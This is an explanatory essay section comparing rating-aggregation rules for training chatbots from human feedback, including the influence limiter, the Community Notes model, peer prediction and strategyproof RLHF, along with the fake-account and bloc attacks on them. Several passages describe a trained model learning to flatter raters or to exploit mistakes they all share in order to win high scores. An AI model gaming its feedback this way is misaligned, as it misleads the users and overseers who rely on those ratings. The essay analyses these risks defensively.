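The "influence limiter" predicts how a user, or a group that receives the same recommendations, will rate an item, and records how each rater's vote changes the prediction. When the user later rates the item, the rater gains credit if the change reduced the error and loses credit if it increased the error. The rater's next vote can do no more damage than the credit earned so far plus a small allowance of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the developer wants to withstand and c is the total damage the developer will accept from them.

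For example, let n be 1,000 and c be 10, so a new account has an allowance of 0.01. The system predicts a 0.5 chance that a user will like an answer, and the new account's vote would normally raise this to 0.6. If the user disliked the answer, that change would increase the squared error by 0.11, from 0.25 to 0.36. This exceeds the allowance, so the limiter caps the prediction at about 0.51. If the user likes the answer, the error falls by about 0.01 and the allowance roughly doubles. After four such successes, the account's fifth vote counts in full.

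An attacker can still build up credit and then use it to rate dishonestly, but he must first have improved the predictions by almost as much as he later damages them. Raters who want as much influence as possible do best by rating honestly. However, the limiter treats all errors alike, so an attacker could earn credit by rating recipes honestly and use it to rate medicines dishonestly. Keeping separate credit for each topic would prevent this, but honest raters would then have to build up credit again on each new topic.

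The limiter also loses information from honest votes while new raters earn credit. Resnick and Sami prove that the loss from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c), and that any equally robust rule must lose about as much in the worst case. In the example, protecting against a million fake accounts instead of 1,000 would raise the number of successes needed from four to about 14. The wait is unavoidable because some accounts that vote at random will be right several times in a row by luck. No useful rule can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, because it would have to ignore every rater.

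This guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each vote on a prediction. Resnick and Sami leave open how to stop an attacker whose votes mislead later predictions. A more basic problem for chatbots is that the limiter can assess a rater only when the target user also rates the item, and users rarely rate anything. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* presents a later protocol that limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent user and simultaneously protects several honest groups with incompatible tastes. It was designed for people deciding whether to interact with each other, so a developer would have to adapt it to votes on outputs.

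### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, looks for support from people who usually disagree. Contributors write notes on potentially misleading posts, and other contributors rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The core algorithm predicts the rating of note n by rater u as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

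The constant μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, $i_u$ is how generous the rater is, and $i_n$ is the note effect, which serves as the note's score. The last term, the product of the rater's position and the note's position, raises the prediction when both are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The algorithm estimates these positions from past ratings, and they usually correspond to political orientation, as Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gaming Consensus*.

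The fit minimises the squared prediction errors plus penalties on large values. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the penalties as 0.15 for the rater and note effects and 0.03 for the positions. When only one side likes a note, giving it a position on that side therefore explains the ratings with the smallest penalty. X shows a note as helpful if its effect is at least 0.40. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the basic rule also requires the note's position to be between −0.5 and 0.5.

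The table applies this to one note. The constant is 0.2, raters are equally generous, positions are fixed at +1 and −1, and penalties grow with the number of ratings.

| Ratings of the note | Share "helpful" | Note effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 "helpful" from one side, 10 "not helpful" from the other | 50% | 0.26 |
| The same, plus 80 more "helpful" from the first side | 90% | 0.24 |
| 10 "helpful" from each side | 100% | 0.70 |

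The 80 extra votes raise approval from 50% to 90%, so a score based on approval rate would have rewarded the bloc. But they slightly lower the note effect, because they match the pattern expected for a note that appeals to one side. A bloc near the centre is harder to stop, since unanimous support from raters at a position of 0.1 would give a note effect of 0.67. X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from raters on each side of zero.

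The main drawback is that most notes never appear. Selvam and colleagues counted 1.85 million notes in data up to January 2025. X showed 7.9% of them as helpful, although almost 60% of individual ratings were "helpful". Another 88.1% needed more ratings, and raters had rejected 4.0%. In the data from the system's initial rollout described by *Birdwatch* (2022), half the notes had four or fewer ratings. A post can spread uncorrected while its note waits for enough raters from both sides, and X may extend the wait by holding back a provisionally helpful note to collect more ratings.

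Selvam and colleagues, who include four X Community Notes staff, also tested how easily coordinated accounts could fake agreement between the two sides. Because a rater's position depends on past ratings, an attacker can build up accounts with apparently opposing views and have them support the same note. In simulations on real data, fewer than ten added ratings could lift as many as 10.7% of below-median notes over the threshold. So few ratings could not lift any note scoring below −0.05 that far. They also found that a "not helpful" vote can occasionally raise a note's score by changing the estimate of which side the note appeals to.

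These percentages are for the core algorithm without X's other safeguards. The company looks for accounts that often vote together and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. After this research, it added a check that scores each note using only ratings it requested from contributors, and it withholds the note if that score differs too much from the overall score. An attacker can't count on X asking his accounts for ratings. If a random 1% of raters scored each note, he would need about 100 times as many accounts. The simulations also leave out the extra ratings a note attracts once it becomes visible, which can remove an undeserved "helpful" label.

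A private chatbot answer normally has only one reader, so a developer would have to show the same answer to many people or apply the rule to versions of a model. Those users might also disagree mainly about length or warmth. A single scale would then favour answers that suit both tastes but give little protection against a political bloc whose members have varied tastes in style. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) fits the Community Notes model with two positions per rater instead of one. Selvam and colleagues warn that extra scales may pick up differences in tone or humour instead of meaningful disagreements.

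*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and others, 2025) proposes letting language models write notes while people continue to decide which ones appear. The models would then train on those people's ratings. Rewarding a model for the note effect instead of raw approval gives it much less reason to flatter one political side. But this would still reward errors that both sides overlook, and the model could learn to write notes that sound fair to everyone without being accurate.

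### Rewarding reports when nobody knows the answer

Peer prediction rewards a rater according to how well her report predicts another rater's report. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 for subjective judgements that nobody can verify. It uses a proper scoring rule, which gives a rater the highest expected score when she reports what she believes.

Suppose half of all answers are good, and two raters each judge an answer correctly 80% of the time. If Ann thinks an answer is good, there is a 68% chance that Bea does too. When Ann reports "good", the system predicts a 0.68 chance that Bea will report "good", and when Ann reports "bad" it predicts 0.32. Ann's score is 1 minus the squared error of this prediction. If she thinks the answer is good and Bea is honest, Ann scores 0.78 on average by reporting "good" and 0.65 by reporting "bad".

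Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither rater gains by changing her strategy alone. Unfortunately, always reporting "good" is also an equilibrium, and it earns each rater 0.90, more than honesty does.

Later versions compare ratings across several answers. In a simple one, Ann earns a point if she and Bea give the same rating to one answer, and loses a point if her rating of a second answer matches Bea's rating of a third. Honest raters earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average. Raters who always report "good" earn 1 − 1 = 0. But if both approve every answer above the median length and reject the rest, their ratings always match on the same answer and match half the time on different ones, so they earn 0.50 on average. A developer could therefore pay raters more for judging length than for judging quality.

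The Bayesian truth serum, proposed by Drazen Prelec in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{\text{actual share}}{\text{predicted share}}$$

For example, suppose 100 people read the reply about cooked rice and 30 report that it omits an important danger, although the group predicted that only 10% would. Their answer scores log(0.30/0.10) = 1.10, while the majority's answer scores log(0.70/0.90) = −0.25. A separate reward for accurate predictions gives people a reason to predict honestly. The method suits this case because people who know about the danger often also know that most others don't.

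If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, the score is zero. Fake accounts are a more serious problem. Honest people won't predict that 50 accounts will call a rival's harmless reply dangerous, so the false claim will be more common than predicted and score well. An attacker may also ignore the reward, because a company that wants its model in first place has more to gain from the ranking than from payments for honest votes.

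Newer methods score written judgements. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, introduce GEM, which measures how much a text x helps a language model predict another person's text y on the same subject:

$$\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y)$$

If reading one review of a scientific paper makes the other review a thousand times more likely, the score is the natural log of 1,000, or about 6.9. A language model first rewrites both texts to remove differences in style. The GEM-S variant also gives the model a summary, such as the paper's abstract, so a review earns little credit for repeating it.

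On scientific reviews, GEM's scores correlated with human ratings about as well as a GPT-4o examiner's did. The examiner gave reviews significantly higher scores after Xu and colleagues had a language model rephrase them or added the same meaningless sentences to each one. GEM and GEM-S were the only metrics tested that didn't reward these changes. This is good evidence that they resist padding and polishing, but training a model to raise its GEM score might expose other weaknesses. GEM also gives little credit for a correct criticism that the other reviewer missed, and it can give a lot for a mistake that both reviewers make.

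Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, describe a related method that, unlike peer prediction, needs a reference answer. They used it to grade students' reviews of each other's homework. A language model breaks the instructor's reviews into points and checks whether a student's review agrees with, contradicts or omits each one. A correct report of something surprising scores highest, a wrong one scores low, and "I don't know" scores in between. The resulting scores matched students' overall grades better than the instructor's own scores of their reviews did. Wu and Hartline suggest that such rules might prevent manipulation in training from human feedback, but they don't test this.

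### Preferences that nobody gains by misreporting

A rule is strategyproof if no rater can get a result she prefers by misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods for training on several people's preferences are not strategyproof. It also cites research finding that ordinary training from human feedback implicitly combines preferences by the Borda count, so raters can manipulate it much as voters can manipulate a leaderboard.

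One of their examples has two raters and two options, which could be two styles of answer. Style A provides 0.5 units of detail and 0.5 of warmth. Style B provides 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. Ann values only detail and Bea values only warmth, so A is worth 1 to them in total and B is worth 0.75. A method that maximises the total chooses A. But if Ann pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, A's reported total falls to 0.5 and the method chooses B. Ann's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the real total falls from 1 to 0.75.

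In extreme cases, a single dishonest rater can do far more damage, but a method that prevents every such lie can also produce poor results. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total in the worst case. The proof relies on a theorem from the 1970s by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. When there are at least three options, a strategyproof voting rule without randomness must either follow one fixed voter or choose between only two of the options. If the rule follows one of ten raters, her favourite style may be worthless to the other nine.

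The Pessimistic Median of MLEs method relies on two assumptions. Each person's preferences must be a weighted sum of known features, such as detail and warmth, and the model must be able to change each feature without affecting the others. The method estimates each rater's weights and takes the median for each feature. It then picks the model behaviour whose worst plausible result, given the uncertainty in the estimates, is best.

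For example, three raters give warmth weights of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, so both the average and the median are 0.1. If the third rater exaggerates and reports 40, the average jumps to 13.3 but the median stays at 0.1. Because developers can only estimate the weights from choices, a rater may still gain slightly by lying. The most she can gain shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{d/n}$$

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons she makes. Four times as many comparisons therefore halve the limit, provided they cover the full range of ways the model might behave.

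Medians ignore how strongly people feel. Suppose an assistant gives detailed descriptions of images. Two of three users find them slightly annoying and give them a weight of −0.1 each, while the third is blind and gives them a weight of 2. The weights add up to 1.8, but the median is −0.1, so the method removes the descriptions. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the method approaches the best possible result with enough raters and comparisons, but their proof treats the median as approaching the average, which is reasonable when preferences are spread symmetrically. In this example, the median would still be −0.1 with a million users in the same proportions.

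The method also needs a lot of data from each person. Even when all k raters agree completely, the guaranteed limit on the error is k times larger than for one rater. With ten raters, reducing the limit to the single-rater level would take 100 times as many comparisons from each. The actual error may be much smaller than the limit, but most chatbot users vote too rarely for a developer to estimate their individual weights, so the method is more realistic for paid annotators. Fake identities defeat the method once they outnumber honest raters, because they then control every median.

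### Which rule stops which threat

| Rule | Lone liar | Fake identities | Organised bloc | Honest shared mistake | Model that pleases everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint estimate of answers and accuracy | Gets little or negative weight | Can take over | Can take over if it votes together | Accepts the mistake | Scores high |
| EigenTrust | Has little influence without trusted supporters | Can inflate a score, within a limit | Limited by the trust it receives from outside | Spreads trust to people who share the mistake | Scores high |
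| Influence limiter | Can do limited damage | Limited up to a planned number | Limited up to the same number | Rewards those who predict it | Scores high |
| Community Notes model | Has little effect | Stops one-sided accounts, but not always staged agreement | Mostly stops a one-sided bloc | Accepts it if both sides make it | Scores high |
| Peer prediction | Loses reward but may not care | Can reward one another | Can agree on a signal | Rewards agreement with it | Scores high |
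| Pessimistic median | Gains little | Control it with a majority | Controls it with a majority | Follows the majority | Scores high |

The last two columns are so alike because all these rules compute a score from people's reports. If every traveller thanks the assistant equally for a real booking and a false one, the two outputs get identical ratings, and no formula that uses only those ratings can give them different scores.

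Some of the rules can penalise a rater for noticing the mistake. Suppose a rater notices the false booking and lowers her prediction of its approval from 0.5 to 0.4. The traveller then gives it a thumbs-up, so her squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.36 and she loses 0.11 of her credit under the influence limiter. The Bayesian truth serum can reward her if enough others also notice the mistake and the group didn't expect them to, but it can't help if nobody notices.

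A model that pleases everyone is harder to deal with because training can produce new mistakes that raters share. Dawid and Skene's method assumes that raters make errors independently, but one persuasive answer can mislead all of them in the same way. In Community Notes, flattery that both sides enjoy would raise the note effect, because differences between the sides don't explain the approval. Rules that discourage dishonest votes may not help, since every rater can be sincere.

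Adding audited outputs to raters' records would help, because raters would then gain weight by catching faults that most users miss. But a fault that every rater misses would still go uncorrected unless the auditors' verdicts also counted towards the score.
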